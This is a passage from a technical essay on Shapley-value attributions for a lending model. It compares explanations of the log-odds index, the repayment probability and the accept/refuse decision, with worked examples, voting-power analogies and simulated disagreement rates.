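Savings get +0.044. The below-average income therefore counts against the applicant on the index and in the applicant's favour in probability.

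This can happen because the two scales have different baselines. The applicant's index of 0.8 is below the average index of 1, but the applicant's 79% chance of repayment is above the average chance of 66%. An applicant with an index of exactly 1 would have an 84% chance. A higher index can raise that by at most 16 points, while a lower one can reduce it almost to zero, so the spread of incomes pulls the average chance down. Learning that an income is close to average can therefore raise the predicted chance, because it rules out large decreases but only small increases.

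Kumar and Chandran show that reversals of this kind must occur whenever the intercept is positive. If both inputs are exactly average, their index attributions are zero but their probability attributions are positive. In this example they are +0.135 for income and +0.048 for savings. The attributions change smoothly, so values slightly below average must also get positive attributions in probability. With average savings, this lasts until income is about 0.5 below average, or a quarter of a standard deviation. (The formulas in the paper's discussion of signs print $\lambda$ where its appendix correctly has $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The difference affects only logit models, because $\lambda$ is 1 for a probit.)

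High savings can have the same effect without a positive intercept. In the original model with an intercept of 0, an applicant with an income of −0.2 and savings of 2 gets an attribution of about +0.047 for income.

The low income has a positive attribution, but in the example with an intercept of 1, raising the income to the average would increase the probability of repayment from 79% to 84%. The attribution compares the actual income with an unknown one, so someone who reads it as a comparison with an average income will draw the wrong conclusion. The two comparisons give the same answer on the index, which is one reason its attributions are easier to read.

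### Interactions created by the conversion

Income adds 1 to the expected index whether or not the lender already knows the savings. In probability it adds 0.260 in one case and 0.305 in the other. The inputs therefore interact in probability, although the model only ever adds them together. The size of the interaction is

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the original applicant this is 0.044, while on the index it is zero. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally:

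$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Income gets 0.260 for its effect alone and 0.022 for its half of the interaction. Savings get 0.173 and 0.022. The final attributions give only the sums, so they don't show how much comes from the interaction.

The interaction is positive because the lender averages over the hidden input. Averaging reduces the effect of the first good value, since the other might still be bad, and the second good value removes that doubt. If hidden inputs were fixed at their averages instead, the interaction would be $\Phi(2) - 2\Phi(1) + \Phi(0)$, or −0.205. The second good value would then add less than the first because the probability curve flattens as the index rises from 0 to 2.

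The interaction also means that an input's attribution depends on the values of other inputs. For an applicant with an income of 1, the attribution for income is as follows:

| Savings | Attribution for income, index | Attribution for income, probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.222 |

Raising an applicant's income always raises the attribution for income. Kumar and Chandran point out that raising the applicant's savings can either raise or lower that attribution. Income affects the predicted probability most when repayment is otherwise in doubt, and less when savings are very low or very high.

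Some researchers regard this as a reason to avoid the probability scale. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) studies a variant of the Shapley value that uses only some of the possible feature orders, such as those in which causes come before effects. It recommends explaining log-odds where possible, because probabilities generally aren't additive and explaining them brings in nonlinear effects. This is a good argument if the purpose is to show how the model combines its inputs, but the interactions are part of explaining where a probability came from.

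### How rare bonuses lose their importance

In the example from SHAP's documentation, with a common bonus of 1 for input A and a rare bonus of 100 for input B, converting the score to a probability changed the attributions from −0.506 and −6.0 to −0.113 and −0.027. The four expected values show why the order reversed:

| Inputs known | Expected score | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.506 | 0.640 |
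| A | 6.000 | 0.530 |
| B | 0.506 | 0.617 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.500 |

On the score, each loss is the chance of the missed bonus times its size. In probability, the loss also depends on which input the lender learns first. If the lender already knows A, learning B removes a 6% chance of gaining 0.5, a loss of 0.030. If A is still unknown, the expected probability without the bonus for B is 0.617 instead of 0.5, so there is less to gain and the loss is 0.023. B's attribution is the average, about −0.027. Learning A lowers the probability by 0.117 if B is known and by 0.110 if it isn't.

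If the rare bonus were 1,000 instead of 100, B's attribution on the score would grow to −60. In probability it would stay at −0.027, because a score of 100 already gives a probability of practically 1. Since enlarging an already decisive effect doesn't make it more important in probability, this method avoids the earlier objection to log-odds, where doubling the coefficient for a rare bankruptcy doubled the attribution for everyone without one.

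### The case for explaining probabilities

The best reason to use this scale is that many decisions depend directly on the probability. Kumar and Chandran recommend matching the explanation to the use of the model, and consider the probability appropriate when a bank is estimating the chance of default. The bank's expected loss on a loan is that chance multiplied by the amount it would lose in a default, so multiplying an attribution in probability by the same amount converts it into money.

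If the applicant wants to borrow $10,000 and the lender would lose all of it in a default, the expected loss is $5,000 for an unknown applicant and about $230 for this one. Income accounts for about $2,820 of the reduction and savings for about $1,950. A lender could use these amounts to set an interest rate, whereas attributions of one standard deviation each have no fixed value in dollars. The lender could also add up the probability attributions across thousands of loans to explain the expected number of defaults, which adding up log-odds would not do.

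If the model is accurate, the intermediate values are also repayment rates that the lender can observe. For example, 76% of applicants with an income of 1 will repay, which is $v(\{1\})$. The same group's expected index is 1, which converts to 84% rather than the group's repayment rate. Sudjianto and Burakov give conditions under which a model's attributions agree with the evidence in the population. One is that the analyst averages over missing inputs in probability, even if the final result is in log-odds.

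For the same reason, attributions in probability change less when the lender removes an input from the model. Without data on savings, the index attribution for income fell from 1 to 0.71. Its attribution in probability would fall only from 0.282 to 0.260. Income would lose only its half of the interaction with savings, because the simpler model gives this applicant a probability of 0.760, the same as the full model gives when savings are hidden.

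Some evidence also suggests that people find probabilities easier to use. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan. Participants saw the coefficients of a small logit model and of an alternative model whose coefficients were in probability, then predicted how each model's output would change when one input changed. With the alternative model, their success rate was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the size of the change, but only 3 to 16 points higher for its direction.

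The study doesn't directly test Shapley attributions. The alternative model replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, so a coefficient had the same effect on everyone between those limits. An attribution of 0.282 doesn't describe a constant effect of this kind, and an applicant can't use it to work out what a higher income would do. Dervovic and colleagues also didn't tell participants what kind of models they were looking at, which made the logit coefficients especially hard to interpret. The results favour probability as a unit but are weaker evidence for Shapley attributions in that unit.

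### Objections and replies

One objection is that the attributions depend too much on who else applies. Two lenders could use the same model and have applicants with the same average income and savings, yet explain the same person's probability differently because incomes vary more among one lender's applicants. The person might reasonably feel that the spread of other people's incomes has nothing to do with their own application.

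The reply is that every Shapley attribution compares a person with other people. Index attributions already depend on the average applicant, and if incomes vary widely, learning someone's income tells the lender more. This is convincing if the explanation is about what the lender learned from each input, but less so if it is meant to describe how the model treats the applicant, since the coefficients are the same at both lenders.

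The dependence on other inputs is also a practical problem, because a lender can't publish a single table giving the points for each level of income, as it can on the index. Two applicants with the same income could compare their explanations and see income credited with 0.301 in one and 0.222 in the other. The difference is real, because the same income raises the probability of repayment more for the applicant whose repayment is more in doubt, but the lender would have to explain that as well.

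Machine learning researchers' most common objection to attributions in probability is that probabilities compress large effects. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the neural network attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an extreme example. A model adds two inputs and applies the logistic curve, and both inputs are zero in the comparison case. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the first gets an attribution of 0.5 and the second gets 0. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input's attribution halves even though its value has doubled. Shapley values calculated against the same comparison case are identical. The paper therefore recommends explaining the log-odds.

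Compression also occurs at less extreme values. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Compression also makes attributions lopsided when one outcome is much more common. If 95% of borrowers repay, the attributions for an excellent applicant sum to at most 0.05, while those for a terrible one sum to almost −0.95.

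Whether this is a fault depends on what the user cares about. SHAP's documentation compares strong evidence that moves a probability from 98% to 99.99% with weaker evidence that moves one from 50% to 60%. In log-odds, the first change is about thirteen times as large as the second. In probability, it is about a fifth as large, and a lender calculating expected losses would rank the changes the same way. Sharing the credit is also reasonable in the DeepLIFT example, because either input alone would have made the outcome nearly certain.

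The reply is weaker where the rare outcome is a disaster. Raising the probability of success from 98% to 99.99% cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000. An engineer trying to make a system safe may care a great deal about which input produced that change, and an attribution of less than 0.02 is easy to miss. Multiplying the attribution by the harm a failure would cause helps, but only if someone can put a number on that harm.

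Finally, exact attributions in probability are hard to calculate. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that the problem is #P-hard for logit models, even with independent inputs. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The paper also shows that, for independent inputs with a limited number of possible values, calculating the Shapley values is essentially as hard as calculating the baseline. The baseline on the index needs only the averages of the inputs, but the baseline in probability is the expected probability, which can depend on every combination of their values.

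The result concerns exact attributions in the worst case. A lender with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 combinations to check, and a lender with many more inputs can estimate the attributions from random samples.

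## Attributions for a yes-or-no decision

The lender's decision is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, so its expected value is the chance that the lender accepts. With a threshold of $t$ on the index, and hidden inputs that leave the index normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, that chance is

$$P(\eta \ge t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

The threshold in the running example is 0, which gives four expected decisions:

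| What the lender knows | Expected index | Standard deviation of the index | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.24 | $\Phi(0) = 0.500$ |
| Income only | 1 | 1 | $\Phi(1) = 0.841$ |
| Savings only | 1 | 2 | $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$ |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Income adds 0.341 if the lender learns it first and 0.309 if the lender learns it second, so its attribution is 0.325. Savings add 0.191 if the lender learns them first and 0.159 if second, so their attribution is 0.175. Income's share of the total is 65%, compared with 59% for the probability and 50% for the index.

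The formula is almost the same as the one for probabilities, which divides by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ instead of $\sigma$. The extra 1 is the variance of luck, which doesn't affect the decision because the lender makes it before finding out whether the applicant repays. For the same reason, a logit model needs no approximation on this scale. If its coefficients are 1.6 times those of the probit, $\mu$, $t$ and $\sigma$ all grow by that factor and the attributions don't change.

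### How one input can settle the decision

Kumar and Chandran explain the role of variance with an applicant whose income and savings are both 0.1. Incomes vary widely, while savings rarely move the index by more than 0.1. A lender who knows only the income can therefore be almost certain of accepting, because the savings are very unlikely to change the outcome, but one who knows only the savings has learned very little about the decision.

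With standard deviations of 2 for income and 0.05 for savings, the chance of acceptance is 98% given income alone and 52% given savings alone. Income gets an attribution of 0.479 and savings get 0.021, although income and savings have equal values and add equally to the index.

As with probabilities, the effect of variance can make a below-average value count in the applicant's favour. In the running example, an applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of −0.4 has an index of 0.1, which is just enough for approval. The savings get −0.4 on the index and −0.085 in probability, but +0.115 for the decision. When the lender knows only the income, there is a 31% chance that the savings are low enough to cause a refusal. Learning that they are only slightly below average removes that chance.

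### The jump at the threshold

Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of −0.99. The index is 0.01 and the lender accepts. If the savings were −1.01, the lender would refuse. The attributions on the three scales are as follows:

| Output | Input | Savings of −0.99 (accepted) | Savings of −1.01 (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Income | 1 | 1 |
| | Savings | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| Probability | Income | 0.218 | 0.215 |
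| | Savings | −0.214 | −0.219 |
| Decision | Income | 0.516 | 0.017 |
| | Savings | −0.016 | −0.517 |

The probability of repayment falls only from 50.4% to 49.6%, and the attributions for the first two outputs hardly change. But for the decision, Shapley values attribute the acceptance entirely to income and the refusal entirely to savings.

Both decision attributions fall by about 0.5. This equal split holds for any number of inputs. Suppose $k$ inputs have nonzero coefficients and continuous distributions, so that a hidden input has zero probability of taking any particular value.

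If a set $S$ leaves out at least one of the $k$ inputs, $v(S)$ is a chance of acceptance, and it changes only slightly when the applicant crosses the threshold. If $S$ contains all $k$, $v(S)$ is the decision itself, which jumps by 1. Whatever order the lender reveals the inputs in, the whole jump goes to whichever of the $k$ inputs comes last. Each of them comes last in $1/k$ of the orders, so its attribution jumps by $1/k$. Inputs with a coefficient of zero get none of the jump.

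This argument doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients, so an input that barely affects the index can still receive a substantial attribution. Suppose the model had a third input with a coefficient so small that it rarely moves the index by more than 0.02. An applicant with an income of 1, savings of −1 and an average value of the third input has an index of exactly 0, and the lender accepts. The attributions are 0.433 for income, −0.100 for savings and 0.167 for the third input. If the savings were very slightly lower, each attribution would fall by 1/3, to 0.100, −0.433 and −0.167.

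In the first case, the almost irrelevant third input gets a larger attribution than savings because the case is so close that even a tiny effect could decide it. A small change in savings, to −0.97, would bring the third input's attribution close to zero.

The split is unequal if many applicants share exactly the same value. If one in five had an income of exactly 1, a lender who knew only the savings would also see the chance of acceptance drop by 0.2 as the savings fell below −1. Income would then get 0.4 of the jump and savings 0.6.

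### Inputs as voters

Political scientists have a similar problem when they measure power in a committee. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applies the Shapley value to voting bodies, including the United States Congress. Members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time, in a random order, and the pivotal member is the one who turns the coalition from losing to winning. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal.

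Power on this measure can be very different from the number of votes. If three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 51, any two can pass it, so each member, including the one with 2 votes, is pivotal in a third of the orders. The third input in the lender's model gets its share of the jump in the same way.

To turn a lending decision into a vote, the lender can compare the applicant with one other person, whom Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call a reference. The lender starts with the reference's values and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's. No input is uncertain, so the decision at each step is either 0 or 1. The table compares the original applicant, with an income and savings of 1, with three references:

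| Reference's income and savings | Reference's decision | If income is replaced first | If savings are replaced first | Attributions for income and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 0 | Refused | Income tips it to acceptance | Income tips it to acceptance | 1 and 0 |
| −2 and −2 | Refused | Savings tip it to acceptance | Income tips it to acceptance | ½ and ½ |
| 3 and −2 | Accepted | Income tips it to refusal, then savings tip it back | No change | −½ and ½ |

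An input's attribution is the share of orders in which replacing it changes the decision from refusal to acceptance, minus the share in which replacing it does the reverse. If the applicant is at least as good as the reference on every input, no replacement can cause a refusal, and the attribution equals the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out this link in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*.

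Refusals can be read the same way, with the signs reversed. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, describe a version of the voting model in which members vote yes or no in turn, and the pivotal vote is the one that settles the outcome, whether that outcome is yes or no.

Merrick and Taly prove that averaging the attributions over all references gives the general Shapley value, because the general value function is the average of the single-reference value functions and Shapley values are linear. In the running example, the average over all applicants is 0.325 for income and 0.175 for savings. These add up to 0.5 because the attributions sum to 1 against a refused reference and to 0 against an accepted one, and half of all applicants are refused.

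Albini and colleagues compare each case only with cases that received the opposite decision, which makes the attributions sum to 1. Comparing the applicant only with refused applicants would give income an attribution of 0.67 and savings 0.33.

One of their examples has the same structure as a lender's rule of accepting anyone who has a job and either a house or both savings and a guarantor. Compared with a reference person who has none of these, a person with all four gets attributions of 7/12 for the job, 3/12 for the house, and 1/12 each for the savings and the guarantor. The job gets the most because nobody can be accepted without it. Counting the inputs that differ from the reference would give equal credit to all four and to any other input that differs, even one the lender ignores.

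Merrick and Taly warn that averaging attributions over references can hide large effects with opposite signs. In their example, a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest attribution of any input against more than 60% of the references. Similarly, an input that often changes a yes-or-no decision in both directions could have an attribution near zero.

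Another way to measure influence on decisions ignores the order. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) counts how often changing one input changes the classification across a dataset. If every input has two possible values and the data contain every combination, this count is the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power. In the lending example with four conditions, the equivalent calculation for one reference gives 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1.25, so they can't be read as shares of one decision.

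### Likely decisions and guaranteed decisions

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, think the comparison with voting should go further. They object to value functions that start from an expected output. Shapley and Shubik define a member's power as the chance of being "critical to the success of a winning coalition". Létoffé and colleagues argue that a classifier's equivalent of a winning coalition is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the hidden values are. They propose a value function that is 1 for such a set and 0 for any other.

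The two methods differ even in simple cases. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with high income or high savings, and each is equally likely to be high or low. An applicant has high income and low savings. The expected decision is 3/4 when nothing is known, 1 when only income is known, 1/2 when only savings are known, and 1 when both are known. Income therefore gets an attribution of 3/8 and savings get −1/8. With the alternative value function, income gets 1 and savings get 0, because the high income guarantees acceptance whatever the savings are.

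Létoffé and colleagues require that an input get zero if and only if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision. Someone explaining this acceptance might well agree and leave out the savings. But low savings made acceptance less likely until the lender saw the income, and the −1/8 measures that accurately. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe the lender's changing expectations or the logic of the final decision.

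A drawback of using guarantees is that they don't account for how likely the hidden values are. In the running example, income and savings are normally distributed, with no upper or lower limit, so neither alone can guarantee a decision. Each would get half the credit for every acceptance, including the one where knowing the income made acceptance 98% likely. The method works much better for inputs with a few possible values.

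The complaint about expected outputs also extends beyond yes-or-no decisions. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) report similarly misleading attributions for models with numerical outputs, even when those outputs can't change abruptly. Switching to a smoother output would therefore remove the jump at the threshold without resolving their complaint.

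### Why explain the decision

Loan applicants usually see only the decision, not a score or probability. Kumar and Chandran therefore recommend explaining the decision when a lender uses the model to accept or refuse loans. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) similarly criticizes existing methods for often explaining the probability of a class when the user wants to know why the model chose that class.

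This scale also leaves out changes in the score that can't affect the outcome. In the example from SHAP's documentation, a case missed a common bonus of 1 and a rare bonus of 100, and the rare one accounted for 92% of the difference in score. Suppose a lender accepts any score of at least 1, so either bonus is enough. If the bonuses are independent, the attributions for the refusal are about −0.491 for the common bonus and −0.045 for the rare one, so the common bonus now accounts for 92% of the total. Most accepted applicants relied on it, and the extra 99 points from the rare bonus would not have changed the decision.

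As with probabilities, a lender can add up the attributions for a group, for example to explain why one town's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate.

Explaining the decision may not help much in practice. Albini and colleagues tested attributions for models of home-equity loans, LendingClub loans and personal incomes. In one test, they changed only the inputs with the largest attributions and checked whether the decision changed. The Shapley methods they compared, including ones that explained the model's score, did not differ considerably on any measure, even on this test, where attributions for the decision should do well.

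### Close calls and clear cases

The jump at the threshold is a serious problem if the inputs contain errors. A small mistake in the recorded savings could give an applicant with an index of 0.01 a completely different explanation. Two nearly identical applicants could also receive letters where one describes a good income and the other poor savings.

Some jump is unavoidable, however, because efficiency requires the total of the attributions to change by 1 when the decision flips. The change in emphasis also makes sense, since an accepted applicant wants to know what earned the loan and a refused one wants to know what prevented it. Smoother attributions would make the rule look less abrupt than it is. A lender that dislikes such different outcomes for similar people has a reason to change the rule itself, perhaps by sending close cases to a human reviewer.

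It is harder to defend how this scale makes narrow and wide margins look much alike. In the running example, an applicant whose income and savings are both 0.1 barely passes and gets attributions of 0.26 and 0.24. An applicant with 10 for both passes by a wide margin and gets 0.25 and 0.25.

In fact they are nearly opposites. For the first applicant, neither value alone says much about the decision, and most of the credit goes to whichever the lender learns second. For the second applicant, either value practically guarantees acceptance, so all the credit goes to whichever comes first. Averaging over the two orders hides the difference. (Kumar and Chandran write that the gap between two equal values' attributions grows as the values rise. Here it grows only until both are about 1.36, and then shrinks back towards zero.)

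Reporting the margin next to the attributions would fix part of this. Another option is to use the decision only to choose the references, and then divide the difference in score among the features. Sudjianto and Burakov do this for refused borrowers, comparing them with applicants who passed. The attributions then show how far the borrower fell short, but they can again include differences in score that were larger than necessary.

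The scale gives no information when every case gets the same decision. Kumar and Chandran left some entries blank in their simulations for this reason. With an average index of 1 and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01 for the two inputs, no applicant comes near a threshold of 0, so the expected decision is always 1 and every attribution is zero. As with probabilities, the attributions are also small for a very common outcome. If the lender accepts 99% of applicants, they add up to only 0.01 for an accepted applicant.

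Zero is a fair answer to why this applicant was accepted when others were not, because no applicants were rejected. The inputs still matter to the model, since the same applicants differ in their chance of repaying. Attributions in probability would explain those differences.

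## How often the scales disagree

Disagreements between the scales would matter less if they were rare. To find out how common they are, Kumar and Chandran simulated a million applicants for each of several versions of their two-input model. They used a logit, so the index is in log-odds, and set the threshold at 0. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 for the inputs, as in the running example, they found the following:

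| Average log-odds | Outputs compared | An input's sign differs | The most important input differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 0 | Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| 0 | Log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |
| 1 | Log-odds and probability | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 1 | Probability and decision | 16.81% | 5.24% |
| 1 | Log-odds and decision | 23.94% | 10.77% |

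The most important input is the one whose attribution is furthest from zero. Kumar and Chandran conclude that disagreement grows as the average moves away from the threshold. This is true of every row except the one comparing signs for probability and decision, where disagreement falls slightly.

The paper doesn't specify exactly how sign disagreements were counted, but a direct calculation gives about the reported 21.63% if an applicant counts whenever either input's attribution differs in sign between log-odds and the decision. The first input's attribution differs in sign for about 9.9% of applicants and the second's for about 11.8%, but never both for the same applicant. Switching from log-odds to the decision would change the sign of an attribution for more than a fifth of applicants, but only about 11% of all individual attributions would change sign.

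When the average is 0, the log-odds and decision attributions differ in sign only for applicants with one value above average and one below. Half of all applicants are in this group, and the signs differ for 43% of that half. A typical case is an applicant who narrowly misses approval. In the running example, an applicant with an income of 0.3 and savings of −0.5 has an index of −0.2, so the lender refuses. Income's attribution is +0.3 for the index but −0.142 for the decision.

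The percentages also count large and small reversals equally. In the running example, a below-average income can get an attribution of at most about +0.09 for the probability, but almost +0.25 for the decision. Reversals between log-odds and the decision are therefore potentially much larger, as well as more common, than those between log-odds and probability.

### Checking the rankings by geometry

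The ranking figures for an average of 0 don't need a simulation. The two attributions are equal when each input alone would lead to the same expected output, and this happens along a straight line $x_2 = kx_1$. From Kumar and Chandran's formulas, the slope is

$$k_{\text{index}} = 1, \qquad k_{\text{probability}} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda+\sigma_1^2}{\lambda+\sigma_2^2}}, \qquad k_{\text{decision}} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

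As before, $\lambda$ is about 2.55 for a logit and 1 for a probit. The most important input also changes along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, but that line is the same for all three outputs, so it causes no disagreement. Two outputs $a$ and $b$ disagree only about applicants who fall between their lines. With independent normal inputs, the share of such applicants is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left|\arctan\!\left(k_a\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right) - \arctan\!\left(k_b\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right)\right|$$

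With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the three slopes for the logit are 1, 1.36 and 2. The formula gives 3.53%, 3.43% and 6.96%, almost exactly the simulated figures. The first two add up to the third because the line for probability lies between the other two.

The running example is a probit, where the same standard deviations are larger relative to the random error. The slope of its probability line is 1.58, closer to that of the decision line. The most important input would differ between the index and probability scales for 5.0% of applicants, and between the probability and decision scales for only 2.0%.

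The formula also shows that these rates can't get much higher in a model this simple. If the average is 0, disagreement between the index and the decision peaks at about 7.1%, when one input varies 2.3 times as much as the other, and falls to zero when they vary equally.

### Small and large spreads

Kumar and Chandran also tried much smaller and much larger standard deviations. With an average of 0, the results were:

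| Standard deviations | Disagreement about | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | Sign | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| | Most important input | 0.00% | 6.94% | 6.95% |
| 200 and 100 | Sign | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |
| | Most important input | 6.95% | 0.00% | 6.95% |

With the small spreads, nearly all applicants have log-odds between −0.07 and 0.07. The slope of the logistic curve varies by only about 0.1% over that range, so the probability is almost linear in the log-odds. A linear conversion multiplies every attribution by the same constant, which changes neither signs nor rankings. If the average log-odds is 1, the curve bends slightly within the range, and 0.23% of applicants have an attribution whose sign differs between the two scales.

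With the large spreads, only about 1.6% of applicants have a probability between 1% and 99%. For everyone else, the probability is so close to 0% or 100% that it is practically the same as the decision. The remaining 0.30% of sign disagreements come from applicants near the threshold, where the decision jumps but the probability changes smoothly.

The slope $k_{\text{probability}}$ has the same two limits. When both variances are much smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is close to 1, as for the index. When they are much larger, $\lambda$ has little effect and the slope is close to $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, as for the decision.

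Log-odds and decision attributions disagree equally often in every setting with an average of 0. Multiplying all the inputs by 100 multiplies the log-odds attributions by 100 and does not change the decision attributions, so their signs and rankings stay the same.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. Sudjianto and Burakov studied data on home-equity credit lines in which half of the borrowers had defaulted. They estimated that the average log-odds of default were 1.32 higher for defaulters than for non-defaulters. If the log-odds are roughly normal within each group, the overall standard deviation is about 1.3. In a two-input logit with that much variation, split two to one between the inputs, the log-odds and probability attributions would disagree about the most important input for about 1.9% of applicants, and the probability and decision attributions would disagree for about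 5.1%.

This suggests that probability attributions may often be closer to log-odds attributions than to decision attributions. But most lenders have far fewer defaults than that dataset. This moves the average away from 0 and, in the simulations, makes log-odds and probability attributions disagree more.

### Importance across all applicants

Analysts often rank inputs for a whole model by adding up the sizes of their attributions, ignoring signs. For the index, an input's average size is $\beta_i\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi}$ if the input is normal and its coefficient is positive. The ratio between two inputs is therefore just the ratio of their spreads. Kumar and Chandran simulated the ratios for the other outputs, again with an average of 0:

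| Standard deviations | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 200 and 100 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |

The more variable input gains importance on the last two scales because they also give credit for reducing uncertainty. An average of 1 changes the ratios only slightly, to 2.18 and 2.24 for standard deviations of 2 and 1, and to 6.39 and 6.23 for 5 and 1.

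Kumar and Chandran's figure of 28% for the rise from 5.00 to 6.41 makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the first input's share of the total importance rises only from 83% to 87%. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, its share is 67% for log-odds and 70% for the decision. The first input also ranks first in every simulation, so all three scales give the same overall order.

### Different baselines

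The running example has an intercept of 0, so the baselines of all three outputs match. With an intercept of 1, the average probability is 0.658, the lender accepts 0.673 of applicants, and an applicant with the average index has a probability of 0.841.

Kumar and Chandran show that the average probability is the lowest of the three whenever the intercept is positive and the threshold is 0. The order of the other two depends on the spread of the index. If the spread were tiny, the lender would accept almost everyone and the average probability would be about 0.841.

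Each scale has its own baseline, so the attributions for the same applicant can add up to an advantage on one scale and a disadvantage on another. The earlier applicant with an index of 0.8 was below the average index but above the average probability, so the total is negative on the index scale and positive on the probability scale. About 10% of applicants in this example are in the same position, and about 17% are below average on the index but accepted.

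Kumar and Chandran conclude that attributions with different baselines aren't comparable. But matching the baselines wouldn't make the attributions agree, since their signs still differ for up to 21.63% of applicants when the average is 0.

### Comparing an applicant with an average

An average may also be the wrong thing to compare an applicant with. I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start from research on how people explain events. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley attributions explain why the output was $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, but there may be no case with that average output, so it may not be what anyone would have expected.

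This objection is strongest for decisions, because the average decision is 0.673 and every actual decision is 0 or 1. Some applicants have the average probability of 0.658, but they include people with high incomes and low savings and people with low incomes and high savings, so they don't offer one clear comparison. The objection is weaker for the index, because an applicant with average income and average savings has exactly the average index. However, no applicant can have the average value of a yes-or-no input, such as 0.05 for past bankruptcy.

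The value 0.673 is still meaningful because it is the acceptance rate, and an applicant can sensibly ask why they were accepted when about a third of applicants were not. A lender monitoring its acceptance rate might also want this comparison. The comparison is less useful to someone who wants to know how they differ from a particular successful applicant.

Comparing the applicant with one real person, as Merrick and Taly suggest, answers the objection. It also removes the baseline problem, because the three baselines are then that person's index, probability and decision.

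Using a single reference also prevents sign reversals in a logit or probit model. If the applicant's income is higher than the reference's and the coefficient is positive, replacing the reference's income with the applicant's always raises the index. The replacement therefore never lowers the probability or turns an acceptance into a refusal, whatever order the features are replaced in. The sign disagreements in Kumar and Chandran's simulations thus come entirely from averaging over references. A slightly below-average income counts against the applicant compared with some references and in their favour compared with others, and the weight of each comparison depends on the output being explained.

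Kumar and colleagues have another objection that applies even when inputs are independent. They think Shapley values make intuitive sense for models that add up their inputs but are much less informative for other models. For example, if a model multiplies inputs that each average zero, the expected output is zero until every input is known, so all the inputs get equal credit. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each input gets 6.67.

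This is a point in favour of the index, the only one of the three outputs that is a sum of the inputs. The equal split of the jump at the lender's threshold is a similar effect. It isn't an error, though, if the question is how much each input contributed to the expected output, because no input contributes anything until the others are known.

### Real data and tree models

The simulations cover only two independent normal inputs and an index that adds them up, while real models often have dozens of correlated inputs, many of them skewed or limited to a few values. Kumar and Chandran expect their conclusions to hold for a broader class of models, which is plausible, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to other models. Models with more inputs have more signs that could differ, and often several inputs close to first place, so the scales could well disagree more often.

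Tree models provide similar but less precise evidence. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the inputs to a boosted-tree model of mortality, trained on US health survey data, change order between log-odds and probability. The comparison doesn't include a disagreement rate, and the paper's rescaling shortcut could account for part of the difference.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear change of output. Analysts who want attributions on the other scale therefore have to recalculate them from the model rather than convert the ones they have.

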